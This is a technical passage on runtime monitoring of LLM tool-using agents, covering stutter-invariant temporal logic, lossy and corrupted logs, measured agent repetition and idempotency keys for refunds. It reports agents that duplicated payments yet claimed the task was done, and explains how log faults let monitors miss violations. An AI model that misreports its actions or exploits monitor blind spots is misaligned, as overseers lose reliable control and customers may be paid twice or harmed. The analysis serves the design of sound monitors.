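A property that isn't proximate can still be stutter-sensitive. Kauffman and colleagues' example is GF(p ∧ X q), which requires p to be true infinitely often with q true at the next step. Duplicating finitely many steps doesn't change the verdict, because whether something happens infinitely often depends only on the infinite remainder of the trace, which stays the same. But stutter-equivalent traces may differ in infinitely many places. In Spot's pair of traces for the same formula, one alternates { } and {p, q} forever, and the other doubles every {p, q}, which makes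 the formula true.

This difference can't affect the log of a finished run, which contains only finitely many duplicates. It also doesn't arise for safety properties, because every violation of a safety property shows up in some finite prefix. For a safety property, being immune to stutter, being stutter-invariant and not being proximate are all equivalent.

The paper also gives F(p ∧ X q) as an example of a property that isn't proximate, but this is correct only if p and q are never true at the same step. The trace {p, q}{ }{ }… violates the formula because q is false from the second step on, but duplicating the first step gives {p, q}{p, q}{ }…, which satisfies it. The claim holds if p and q are never true together. Duplication then can't separate a p-step from the q-step that follows it, because the last copy of the p-step still comes directly before the first copy of the q-step. It also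 can't create such a pair, because it only puts identical steps next to each other. A log with one call per step meets this condition if p and q stand for different calls, such as `approve` and `refund`.

### Trustworthy verdicts

No useful rule is immune to loss, but some verdicts remain reliable. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the monitor gives that verdict on the received trace, it would also have given it on the original. A rule is immune exactly if all its verdicts are trustworthy.

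When a log can lose steps but not gain them, the verdict "satisfied" for F a is trustworthy, because any step with a in the received log was also in the original. "Undecided" isn't trustworthy, because the channel may have dropped the only step with a. For G a, the trustworthy verdict is "violated", because a step without a in the received log must also have been in the original. So if a lossy log shows a breach of G ¬delete, the agent did delete a record. If it shows no breach, a deletion may still be among the missing steps.

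G ¬delete is what Kauffman and colleagues call a permissive property, meaning that inserting steps into a violating trace never produces a trace that satisfies it. They prove that a "violated" verdict on a permissive property is trustworthy when steps are lost, because restoring those steps can't repair the violation. For safety properties, the converse also holds, because if inserting some steps would repair a violation, then losing those steps from a correct run would cause a false alarm.

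None of the refund agent's five rules is permissive. Inserting a verification could remove a violation of R1, as could an approval for R2 or R3, a successful call between two failures for R4, or a case closure for R5. A log that drops such steps can therefore cause false alarms for all five rules.

The next table shows that reliability under loss and reliability under stutter are independent. It also shows whether the "violated" verdict can be trusted.

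| Rule | Stutter | Loss | Out-of-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬delete | yes | yes | yes |
| At most two refunds in total | no | yes | yes |
| R1 (verify before lookup) | yes | no | no |
| R3 (one approval per refund) | no | no | no |

Kauffman and colleagues also classified the patterns in a survey of specifications by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. Of the rules that apply to the whole trace, 5.9% require, like R1, that one event or a chain of events come before another. They count all of these as immune to stutter. For the chains, this again requires that no step contain two of the events, since Chechik and Păun found that the usual formulas for chains are sensitive to repeated steps. Under that condition, adjacent duplicates in the log don't change the verdict on these rules, but missing steps can.

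Rules that require a response, such as G(failed → F reply), are far more common, at 56.8%. (The paper's text swaps these two percentages, but response is the most frequent pattern in the survey itself.) The paper counts response rules as immune to every mutation, but only because the monitor always reports "undecided". This immunity doesn't carry over to checks made after the run, when the rule is either true or false on the finished trace and losing the final reply can change the verdict.

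### Corruption and wrong labels

No definite verdict ("violated" or "satisfied") can be trusted when letters in the log may be corrupted, unless every trace satisfies the rule or every trace violates it. Suppose u is a bad prefix of length n and some trace satisfies the rule. The first n letters of that trace are not a bad prefix. If we replace them with the letters of u one at a time, at some point changing a single letter changes the verdict to "violated", so one corrupted letter can cause a false alarm. By the same argument, one corrupted letter can cause a false "satisfied".

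The most likely source of corruption in an agent's log is the labelling function. If an LLM wrongly marks a message as an identity check, the monitor receives {verify} instead of an empty letter. Alamdari and colleagues therefore had to assume perfect labels to prove their monitor sound. Stutter invariance does not protect against this error, because a wrong label replaces a letter rather than repeating one.

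The result assumes that any letter in the log might be wrong. If the designer can limit the number of errors, some verdicts become trustworthy again, and a recent logic makes it possible to calculate which ones.

### One language for faults and verdicts

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, introduce EDMon, a logic that adds operators for mutations and for what a monitor can know to LTL. They evaluate a formula at a pair consisting of the finite prefix s that the system has already sent and the infinite rest of the trace. The main new operators are:

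- D A, which is true if A is true however the trace continues after s;
- ⟨μ⟩A, which is true if the mutation μ can change s into a prefix that makes A true;
- [μ]A, which is true if A is true for every prefix that μ can produce from s;
- ⟨obs⟩A, which is true if A will be true once the system has sent one more step.

The notions from the previous sections can be written as short formulas. The verdict "violated" on a rule A is D ¬A. A rule A is proximate if A ∧ ⟨st⟩¬A or ¬A ∧ ⟨st⟩A is true at some pair, where st is the stutter mutation. The verdict "violated" is trustworthy if ⟨μ⟩D ¬A → D ¬A is true at every pair, which means that if the received prefix is bad, the original was bad too.

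EDMon can also combine, repeat and reverse mutations. The reverse of stutter, written st⁻, removes one of two adjacent copies, as deduplication software does to a log.

The reverse operator can help a monitor avoid false alarms. Suppose A describes something unsafe, and the monitor should raise an alarm only if A is true of the original trace. Ferguson and colleagues show that the best formula to check on the received trace is [μ⁻]A, which is true if every trace that μ could have turned into the received one satisfies A. Any other formula that avoids false alarms is at least as strict, so it misses at least as many real cases.

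Existing monitors can't evaluate [μ⁻]A directly, but it is sometimes equivalent to an ordinary LTL formula. Ferguson and colleagues prove this for counting. If at most l letters are corrupt, seeing an event at k + l steps guarantees it really occurred at k or more, and a lower threshold would not guarantee this. Seeing the event at fewer than k steps guarantees it occurred at fewer than k + l.

Suppose a shop allows two transfers, so a third is a violation, and at most one label in the log is wrong. An alarm threshold of four recorded transfers avoids false alarms, and a threshold of two catches every violation, but no single threshold does both. Duplicates never hide a transfer, so they require a margin only against false alarms. If the logger instead adds at most one duplicate, a threshold of four avoids false alarms and a threshold of three catches every violation.

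A second log can also help establish which steps occurred. Ferguson and colleagues consider one channel that may swap a single adjacent pair of steps and another that may corrupt a single step. Suppose both logs show verify, lookup, approve, refund, with one call per step. Then the first three steps must be correct. If the first channel had swapped two of the four steps, the second log would have to be wrong in two places to match. The last step remains uncertain because the first channel might have swapped it with a fifth step while the second corrupted it.

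### Deduplication, polling and late copies

Adding or removing adjacent duplicates does not change the verdict of a stutter-invariant rule. An engineer can therefore compress the log by keeping one letter from each run of equal letters.

For other rules, deduplication tends to hide violations. It turns {approve}{refund}{refund} into {approve}{refund}, so a second payment disappears from the log before the log reaches the monitor for R3. If the shop lets the agent collect approvals in advance, deduplication can also cause false alarms. The correct run {approve}{approve}{refund}{lookup}{refund} loses an approval, and its second refund then looks unauthorised.

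Deduplication software must also compare neighbouring letters. Some software instead deletes any record that matches an earlier one, even if other records come between them. That is loss, not the reverse of stutter. Consider the rule that every lookup needs a current login:

G(lookup → (¬logout S login)).

This rule is stutter-invariant, and the trace {login}{logout}{login}{lookup} satisfies it. If the software deletes the second login because it matches the first, the monitor receives {login}{logout}{lookup} and reports a violation.

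Late copies can cause the opposite error. Logging software often sends a record again if it gets no confirmation that the first copy arrived. A second copy that arrives right after the first adds only stutter, but if other records arrive in between, the channel has also reordered the log. Suppose the customer logs in and out, and the agent then looks up an order. The true trace, {login}{logout}{lookup}, violates the rule. But if a late copy of the login arrives after the logout, the monitor receives {login}{logout}{login}{lookup} and misses the violation.

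Polling can also duplicate or drop steps in a state encoding. A monitor that reads an account's state at regular intervals may read the same state many times, which only adds stuttering steps. The interval doesn't affect the verdict on a stutter-invariant rule as long as the monitor reads every state at least once. If the account is locked for one second and the monitor polls once a minute, it may miss `locked`, and that step will be absent from the trace.

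Sequence numbers help with most of these faults. Kauffman and colleagues assume that the monitor has no information about what the channel changed, but they note messages from the Mars rover contain sequence numbers, which narrow down where data is missing. If an agent's log assigns each record a number once, when the call happens, a monitor can put late records back in order and discard any record whose number it has already seen. It can then keep two real refunds and drop a copied one, even though all three have the same letter.

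A gap in the step numbers shows that a record is missing, but not what it contained. Kauffman and colleagues describe how Stoller and colleagues used a statistical model of the system to fill such gaps and estimate the probability that a rule held. Numbering doesn't reveal corruption, since a step with the wrong label still has a valid number. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) surveys the wider field.

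## How often agents repeat themselves, and which repetitions are stuttering

Even a perfect log contains repeated steps, because agents often make the same call more than once. Most studies of this repetition were looking for wasted calls, so they compared each call with everything earlier in the run, but stuttering requires two equal letters in a row. The one study that compared consecutive actions found repetition in 1% to 11% of pairs. The others report repetition in 7% to 84% of steps, depending on the agent and on what they count.

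### Repetition anywhere in a run

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop in *DeLoop* as a call that repeats an earlier call in the same run, with the same arguments and the same result. They tested agents on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its whole history. Agents on long tasks often replace older history with a summary to fit the model's context window. With summaries, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of runs, and loops rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Loops became more common as runs with summaries went on, from 4.1% of the first five actions to 42.8% of the sixteenth to twentieth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and 34.3% with summaries.

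Repeated actions in an agent's history can also lead it to keep repeating them. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a history that already contained unproductive repeated actions and asked for the next action. An LLM judge rated that action unfaithful to the history in 21% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

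A broader definition also covers calls that differ from earlier ones but return nothing new. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) simulated a software company with a chat service, a ticket tracker and a code repository. An LLM judge marked a call as redundant if an earlier call had already returned the same information or more, such as opening one ticket after listing them all. About 21% of GPT-5's calls and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were redundant. Giving the agents a separate memory tool didn't reduce the redundancy.

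*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition. Ye and colleagues collected 221 runs of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. A judge model labelled each call removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without losing evidence for its answer. By this standard, 68.0% of calls were removable, and 183 of the runs (82.8%) contained at least one. The paper sorts the waste into three forms, and a run can contain more than one.

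| Form of waste | Runs with it (of 183) | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The call returns nothing new that is relevant | 166 | 42.2% |
| The call closely matches an earlier one in tool, arguments and result | 116 | 68.1% |
| The agent ignores a useful clue and searches elsewhere | 76 | 73.7% |

Only the form in the middle row is repetition in the ordinary sense. In one run, the agent found the right clinical trial with its first search and opened its page with the second call. Seven of the next nine calls were further searches for the same trial number.

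*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest repetition rates. The study tested Jev, a fast decision model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning, on three kinds of text game. It counted a step as repeated only if the agent had already taken the same action in the same observed state at least twice. Even so, repeated steps made up 28% of all steps in household tasks, 68% in cooking games and 84% in map navigation. Slower models that reason probably loop much less on these games. GPT-6-Astra solved them all, in an average of 10 to 15 actions out of a permitted 100.

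### Sorting the repetitions

Suppose first that a letter records the tool, its arguments and its result. A step is then stuttering only if all three match the previous step. Chen and colleagues counted several kinds of repetition in the same Qwen3-8B runs, so we can sort them by whether they are stuttering. The kinds can overlap, and the percentages are shares of all actions.

| Kind of repetition | Full history | With summaries | Can it be stuttering? |
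|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 6.6% | 24.8% | Yes, if no other step comes in between |
| Same call, new result | 8.9% | 10.7% | Only if letters leave out results |
| Same tool, changed arguments | 46.7% | 34.3% | Only if letters leave out arguments |
| Same tool, arguments alternating A, B, A | 0.4% | 0.3% | Only if letters leave out arguments |
| Different call, same result | 21.1% | 22.5% | Only if letters leave out the call |

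The condition in the first row excludes many loops. In one CodeGym run, the agent had to count groups of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, did some other work, and then repeated the search twice in a row. All three searches returned the same server, because the agent had not yet marked it as visited. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the run contains two loops, but only the last search is a stuttering step. The redundant calls that Deshpande and colleagues describe are often further apart. One GPT-5 agent listed its unread messages in its 11th call and again in its 23rd, and another opened the same ticket in its 8th and 25th.

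A cycle such as A, B, A, B contains no stuttering when A and B have different letters, since no letter equals its neighbour. Jev produced a similar cycle in a household task when it examined a microwave, opened it, closed it and examined it again. A stutter-invariant monitor can still detect such cycles. If each step has one call, the X-free formula F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F a)) is true exactly when the agent makes call a, later call b, and later a again.

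The clearest case of harmless stuttering is a read-only call that the agent makes twice in a row with the same result. The two steps have the same letter, and the second changes nothing. Repeated calls that do change something can look the same in the trace. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a step that "adds no new information", so if a refund tool returns "success" twice, the second refund counts as a loop even though the shop has paid twice. None of these studies reports how many of the repeated calls were read-only, which is the figure a designer of safety rules would most want.

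Monitors for safety rules usually have much coarser letters than the ones assumed here, which makes stuttering more common. In the GAIA run about the clinical trial, the agent ran three different Python programs in a row to find one field in a web service's reply. If each letter records only the tool's name, all three calls get the same letter. A monitor whose propositions concern only approvals and refunds assigns the empty letter to every search, file read and Python call, so ten different searches in a row contain nine stuttering steps. Most of the stuttering in such a trace may come from calls the rules don't mention, even if the agent never repeats itself.

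### How much of the measured repetition could be stuttering

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) provide the only direct measurement of how often agents repeat themselves, in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They took 40 runs from each of three coding agents, 2,822 steps in total, and labelled by hand how each action related to the next. They counted a repetition when the agent took the same action again with the same parameters, such as rerunning a test without changing the code.

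| Agent | All consecutive pairs | In successful runs | In failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 10.6% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 5.6% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenHands | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

RepairAgent's runs averaged 34 steps, so a typical run contained three or four immediate repetitions. OpenHands' runs were almost as long, but there was only about one such repetition in every three. These figures may slightly overstate exact stuttering, because Bouzenia and Pradel also counted actions that were worded differently but meant the same. The agents are also old; RepairAgent, for example, used GPT-3.5.

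Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their loops were back-to-back repetitions, but their other results give an upper bound. When their software summarises the history, it keeps the six most recent messages word for word, so if an agent repeats the call it has just made, the earlier copy is still in its context. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in context. In a further 32.1%, every repeated call had been replaced by a summary. So more than half of the looping runs contained no exact back-to-back repetition.

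One of their experiments suggests that immediate repetition is rare even for this small model. They stopped runs at 300 points after a summary and sampled the agent's next call several times. The sampled call matched the previous one in 3.3% of samples, which rose to 48.8% when they deleted the record of that previous call. The 3.3% is only a rough guide, because the experiment was designed to show the effect of the record rather than to estimate how common repetition is. But it is far below the 24.8% of actions that repeated some earlier call and its result.

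Ye and colleagues also applied a mechanical test for near-duplicates to the GAIA runs. It flags a call that uses the same tool as an earlier one, with at least 80% overlap in the arguments and at least 90% overlap with an earlier result. It flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, or 16%. The test would flag any exact immediate repetition, so at most 16% of those calls were stuttering in the strict sense, compared with the 68% that the judge called removable in the earlier sample. Some of the 7,964 calls came from models trained to make fewer calls, so the figure for the original model alone is probably higher.

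Ye and colleagues also found that 17.6% of the original 9B model's runs ended in three or more near-duplicates in a row. These runs were not necessarily stuttering, because each call only had to resemble some earlier call. A run that ended A, B, A, B could also qualify. Yu and colleagues' figures don't isolate stuttering either, since they count both actions of an alternating cycle. In principle, the 84% in map navigation could be nearly all stuttering or contain none. To show how much of the repetition is stuttering, these studies would have to report how often a step matches the one directly before it.

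The amount of repetition also depends on whether the monitor reads the calls that an agent proposes or only those that run. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses to run an exact repeat and returns the earlier result with a warning. The blocker cut the share of runs in which the agent executed a loop from 57.3% to 5.7%. But in 71.3% of runs, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. A monitor that checks calls before they run would read nearly all of these repeated proposals.

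### Steps that do nothing

None of these studies counts empty steps directly, but some report both how many turns the model took and how many calls it made. On CodeGym with summaries, Qwen3-8B took 16.34 turns per task and executed 15.00 actions, so at least 8% of its turns executed nothing. The difference was about 2% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Many of these empty turns probably contained malformed calls. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for its next action at 250 points where it had looped, their software could not parse 14.8% of the replies.

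The GAIA agents had almost no idle turns. The 9B model averaged 9.1 turns and 8.26 calls per question. It ran out of calls on 15.6% of questions and answered the rest, so nearly all of its turns without a call were final answers.

These counts treat a thought and the call that follows it as one step. Some logs instead record each thought as its own step, with the empty letter. If the agent writes a thought before every call, half the steps in such a log are no-ops, and no two calls are adjacent. All the immediate repetition that Bouzenia and Pradel measured would then disappear, and it would return if a filter removed the thoughts.

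### Repetition as a warning sign

Agents that repeat themselves fail more often. Chen and colleagues found that across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Jev solved all 36 of Yu and colleagues' map navigation tasks in which it did not repeat itself, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

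This is partly because hard tasks take longer, and a longer run offers more opportunities to repeat something. Removing the repetition doesn't reliably improve results. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, which cut its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% but raised its success rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B by 7 points. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a coding agent that made the same search in three consecutive steps, then switched to running tests after an automatic reminder. Across 1,350 runs, agents often changed course after such interventions but fixed about as many bugs as before.

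Whether repetition is a bad sign depends on its kind. On CodeGym with the full history, runs in which the agent called the same tool with changed arguments were more likely to succeed than other runs. The alternation A, B, A had the strongest association with failure, with roughly triple the odds, but it occurred in only about 3% of runs. Exact loops were associated with about 60% higher odds of failure.

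According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands counts an agent as stuck once four consecutive steps have the same action and the same result. This rule is stutter-sensitive because it accepts three copies of a step and rejects four. Like R4, which limits consecutive failures, it cannot be expressed as an X-free formula over letters that record only the action and its result. It also misses alternating cycles, however long they last.

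A stutter-invariant monitor therefore discards some evidence that an agent is stuck. That evidence helps predict whether the agent will finish its task, but a stuck agent isn't necessarily breaking a safety rule. It may just be reading the same file over and over. An agent can also do serious damage without repeating anything. In Yu and colleagues' cooking games, for example, a single wrong action, such as destroying an ingredient, can make the task impossible. The table gives the outcomes of 100 games. In the last row, the language model that helped Jev was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and four of those games ended in other ways.

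| Who chose the actions | Won | Lost after an irreversible action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 54 | 3 | 43 |
| Jev, taking its next-best action instead of repeating itself again | 66 | 13 | 21 |
| Jev, with two actions by a language model whenever it looped | 83 | 11 | 2 |

Breaking the loops won more games but also led to more irreversible losses, presumably because games that used to stall now lasted long enough for Jev to make a fatal mistake. When GPT-6-Astra was the helper, all 17 remaining failures followed an irreversible action by Jev, and none ran out of steps. Yu and colleagues conclude that preventing these losses requires a signal before the irreversible action runs, which a loop detector can't provide if the agent hasn't repeated anything yet.

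## Safety rules for which repetition matters

Several safety rules, like OpenHands's loop detector, require counting identical steps. The table gives five such rules for traces whose letters record only calls. Each row shows two stutter-equivalent traces, only one of which satisfies the rule, so no X-free formula over those letters can express it.

| Rule | Formula | Satisfies it | Violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
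| One refund per approval (R3) | G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve)) | {approve}{refund} | {approve}{refund}{refund} |
| At most one refund | ¬F(refund ∧ XF refund) | {refund} | {refund}{refund} |
| At most three failures in a row (R4) | ¬F(failed ∧ X(failed ∧ X(failed ∧ X failed))) | three copies of {failed} | four copies of {failed} |
| Rate limit: no two refunds in any three consecutive steps | ¬F(refund ∧ (X refund ∨ XX refund)) | {refund}{ }{ }{refund} | {refund}{ }{refund} |
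| Deadline: a reply within two steps of a failure | G(failed → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ XX reply)) | {failed}{ }{reply} | {failed}{ }{ }{reply} |

Only part of R3 is out of reach for X-free LTL. If each step has one call, R3 is equivalent to

(¬refund W approve) ∧ ¬F(refund ∧ X(¬approve U refund)).

The part before the ∧ constrains order by ruling out any refund before the first approval, and it contains no X. The part after the ∧ limits the number of refunds by requiring an approval between any two.

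### How many X operators a limit needs

The formula for R4 nests three X operators, and no formula that nests only two can express the rule. This follows from a generalisation of the invariance theorem to every X-depth (the deepest nesting of X in a formula). *An Effective Characterization of Properties Definable by LTL Formulae* (Kučera and Strejček, 2004) proves that once a block contains n + 1 copies of its letter, adding more does not change the value of a formula of X-depth n. The original theorem is the case n = 0.

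The proof needs a stricter notion of partners. Take two traces with the same sequence of blocks, where matching blocks either have equal lengths or both have at least n + 1 letters. Two positions in matching blocks are n-partners if the number of letters left in the block, counting the one at that position, is the same for both or at least n + 1 for both. The claim is that a formula of X-depth at most n has the same value at any two n-partners.

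The new case is X φ, where φ has depth at most n − 1. A step within a block leaves one fewer copy in each trace. The numbers of copies left are still equal, or both at least n, so the new positions are (n − 1)-partners and φ has the same value at both. If the step enters the next block, the condition on block lengths gives the same result. The case for U works as before, except that we now match positions within a block by the number of copies left.

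R4 has to distinguish three failures from four. A formula of depth two has the same value on both, so R4 needs depth three. By the same argument, a limit of k refunds needs k nested X operators, because it has to distinguish k adjacent refunds from k + 1. A limit of 20 refunds therefore needs 20 nested X operators, while a monitor with a counter needs to store only one number. Some authors add counting operators to LTL. These operators shorten long formulas, but Furia and Spoletini note that they add no expressive power. A limit written with them is just as sensitive to repeated steps.

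Kučera and Strejček also prove the converse. Any LTL property that never depends on copies beyond the (n + 1)th can be expressed by a formula of X-depth n. Each extra level of nesting makes new properties expressible. Deciding whether a given formula has an equivalent of X-depth n is PSPACE-complete, as it is for n = 0.

The bound holds only for formulas without past operators. A formula that uses both X and Y can violate it, because it can refer to the steps immediately before and after the current one. For example, F(Y failed ∧ failed ∧ X failed) distinguishes two failures in a row from three, although neither X nor Y is nested.

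### Two occurrences or two episodes

F(p ∧ XF p) is true if p holds at two or more steps. The formula F(p ∧ F(¬p ∧ F p)) also requires a step without p between them, so it is true if p holds in two separate episodes. It contains no X and is therefore stutter-invariant.

| Trace | p at least twice | p in two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| {p}{ } | no | no |
| {p}{p}{ } | yes | no |
| {p}{ }{p} | yes | yes |

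The right formula depends on whether p describes a state or an event. If p means that the customer's account is locked, the number of steps with p depends on how many calls the agent makes while it is locked, so a rule about an account that locks twice should count episodes. If p is a refund call, a payment limit has to count occurrences.

### A refund that times out

Suppose a refund call times out and the agent sends it again. The first request may never have run, may have run but the reply was lost, or may still be running. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, and the shop may pay the refund once or twice.

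Checking before resending helps in some of these cases. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a sandbox of simulated services, including a billing service, and told them to perform every action exactly once. When the service had completed a request but its reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in progress and completed 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending ended in a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

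Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Until the delay ends, every check gives the same result for a request that will run after a long delay as for one that will never run. An agent that always finishes the task when the request never runs must eventually resend it. If the delay is long enough, the agent also resends a request that is only delayed, and the original then runs as well. Waiting works only if the agent knows the maximum delay, and few services document one.

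*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) works out how many effects each choice has when a request has timed out and a search finds no result. Applied to refunds, this analysis gives the following numbers of payments.

| What the agent does next | The first request never ran | It is still running | It ran, but the search is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
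| Resends with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the letters record only calls and failures, both kinds of resend produce the trace {refund, failed}{refund} in every column. No formula over these letters can distinguish one payment from two, even if it uses X, so the monitor needs letters that record more.

### Idempotency keys in the letters

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the server treats any later request with the same key as a resend. In the implementation that the payment company Stripe describes in its documentation page *Idempotent requests*, the server saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for every later request with that key. There is no finished internet standard yet, but *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a working group draft, proposes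 one.

If the log includes the key, the labelling function can compare it with earlier keys. Let `two_keys` become true once the refund calls for an order have used two different keys, and stay true from then on.

| What the agent did after the timeout | Trace |
|---|---|
| Resent the refund with the same key | {refund, failed}{refund} |
| Sent a refund with a new key | {refund, failed}{refund, two_keys} |

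The payment limit is now G ¬two_keys, which doesn't use X. A copied log entry has the same key as the original, so it can't violate the rule either.

R3 can use keys too. Let `first_send` be true at a refund call whose key has not appeared before, and write

G(first_send → Y(¬first_send S approve)).

A resend no longer needs a new approval. This formula is stutter-sensitive, since {approve}{first_send} satisfies it and {approve}{first_send}{first_send} doesn't. But copying a log entry can't produce the longer trace, because the labelling function checks the key and doesn't label the copy first_send.

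Keys prevent most duplicates if the service accepts them. When Li changed the sandbox so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates after a delayed request fell from 61% to 9%. Agents resent a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, none of which led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they resent it, for example by adding "-retry1".

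Some models also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It resent the request with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes. It seems safer for the software around the agent to assign one key to each intended payment.

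How that software builds the key determines which requests the service treats as duplicates. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key is a hash of the agent, the type of action, its content and a time bucket. If a retry falls into the next bucket, it gets a new key and the customer may be paid twice. If two intended refunds of the same amount fall into one bucket, they get the same key and the service pays only one of them.

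A second key doesn't always mean a second payment, either. Stripe returns the saved result even if it was a server error, so resending with the same key can't turn that error into a success. The agent may need a new key, and G ¬two_keys would then raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues consider a retry without key protection justified only with proof that the original request ended without effect and can't take effect later. In their setup, the service keeps each key for 24 hours, after which a resend with the same key is no longer safe.

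### One approval with several tokens

Approvals can be duplicated in the same way as payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The authorisation service issues a single-use token, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token for the same confirmation, and makes a second transfer, having used each token only once.

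If the monitor's letter `approve` records that a token was issued, this run produces the trace {approve}{refund}{approve}{refund}, which satisfies R3. The letter should instead record the user's confirmation and include its identifier, so that a repeated request doesn't count as a new approval.

Agents often create the conditions for this failure by repeating a call. In 10,152 simulated runs with an uncertain outcome, they proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time, and 58% of the time when the reply was lost. A service that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token every time. Xu and colleagues instead store a budget b for each confirmation, usually one, and allow at most b authorisations, b admitted calls and b payments. Their system, CapLease, prevented every repeated payment in these tests. But the limit on payments, unlike the other two, depends on the payment service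 honouring idempotency keys.

### Step windows and clock time

The rate limit and the deadline in the first table measure time in steps, so idle steps distort both. An agent that thinks once between two refunds violates the rate limit, but it can satisfy the limit by thinking twice, even if it issues refunds just as fast. Under the deadline, extra thoughts make a timely reply count as late.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tests a rule of this kind on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may attempt a repair only if someone approved it at most six monitor steps earlier. The monitor counts one step when the agent attempts any tool call and another when the call succeeds. If the agent makes two unrelated calls after the approval, the repair comes five steps after it and the monitor allows it. A third call raises the count to seven, and the monitor blocks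 the repair, however long the calls took. Filtering diagnostic events out of the monitor's input makes an old approval look recent. Ferrando chose the limit of six only for testing and notes that checking how recent an approval really is requires timestamps.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) uses them. Its traces are timed words, in which each letter has a timestamp, and its operators can carry a time interval. F_[0,60] φ is true at a step if φ is true at that step or a later one, at most 60 seconds afterwards. The deadline and the rate limit become

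- G(failed → F_[0,60] reply), and
- G(refund → ¬F_(0,60] refund).

The agent now has a minute to reply, however many thoughts the log records during that minute. The round bracket in the second formula excludes a difference of zero, so the refund doesn't count as its own successor. If the definition allows equal timestamps, a copied entry that keeps its original timestamp doesn't count either. The formula would also miss a real second refund with the same timestamp, so the clock has to be precise enough to give the two refunds different timestamps.

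Idle steps can still change whether an MTL formula is true. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic* (2017) distinguishes a pointwise semantics, in which formulas are evaluated only at moments that have a log entry, from a continuous one, in which they are evaluated at every moment. Under the pointwise semantics, F_[60,60] ¬refund requires a log entry exactly 60 seconds later, and a thought logged at that moment can make it true. The two formulas above avoid this problem because they only check whether a reply or refund occurs, and neither occurs at an idle step.

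Larger limits, such as 100 calls per minute, are easier to write in a language that can count or add up values. *SoK* notes that past-time LTL can express an alarm within k steps but has no arithmetic for rates over a rolling window.

The log must also contain the data that the rules check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined recorded attacks from two agent security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, and found that approvals, timestamps and state changes were mostly missing. On those traces, temporal rules could do no better than a list of risky keywords.

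### Endless loops

A safety monitor that ignores stuttering can't stop an agent from repeating a permitted call forever. Each repeat has the same letter as the first call, so it leaves the monitor's state unchanged and the monitor permits it too. The rule F reply forbids such a loop, but it is a liveness property, so the monitor can never report a violation of it while the agent is still running.

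Cycles of different calls are a partial exception, because the X-free rule G ¬(a ∧ F(b ∧ F a)) stops an agent as soon as it returns from call b to call a. A higher limit requires a larger formula. Kučera and Strejček's result on repeated blocks of letters implies that an X-free rule that permits k rounds of a cycle and forbids k + 1 must nest its until operators at least k + 1 deep.

If each call in the loop pays out money, an X-free limit on the total, such as G ¬paid200, stops the agent at the threshold. Other loops may only waste time and computing resources, and stopping them takes a counter or a clock. *AgentCap* (2026) provides both by giving each permission token a call budget and an expiry time, which a gateway checks before every call.

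A deadline turns the obligation to reply into a safety property, because a violation is certain once the deadline passes without a reply. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the Decidability and Complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Words*, include such time-bounded responses in their safety fragment of MTL. The monitor needs its own clock to enforce the deadline, because if the agent hangs and the log receives no new entries, no later timestamp will show that the deadline has passed.

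### A split specification for the refund agent

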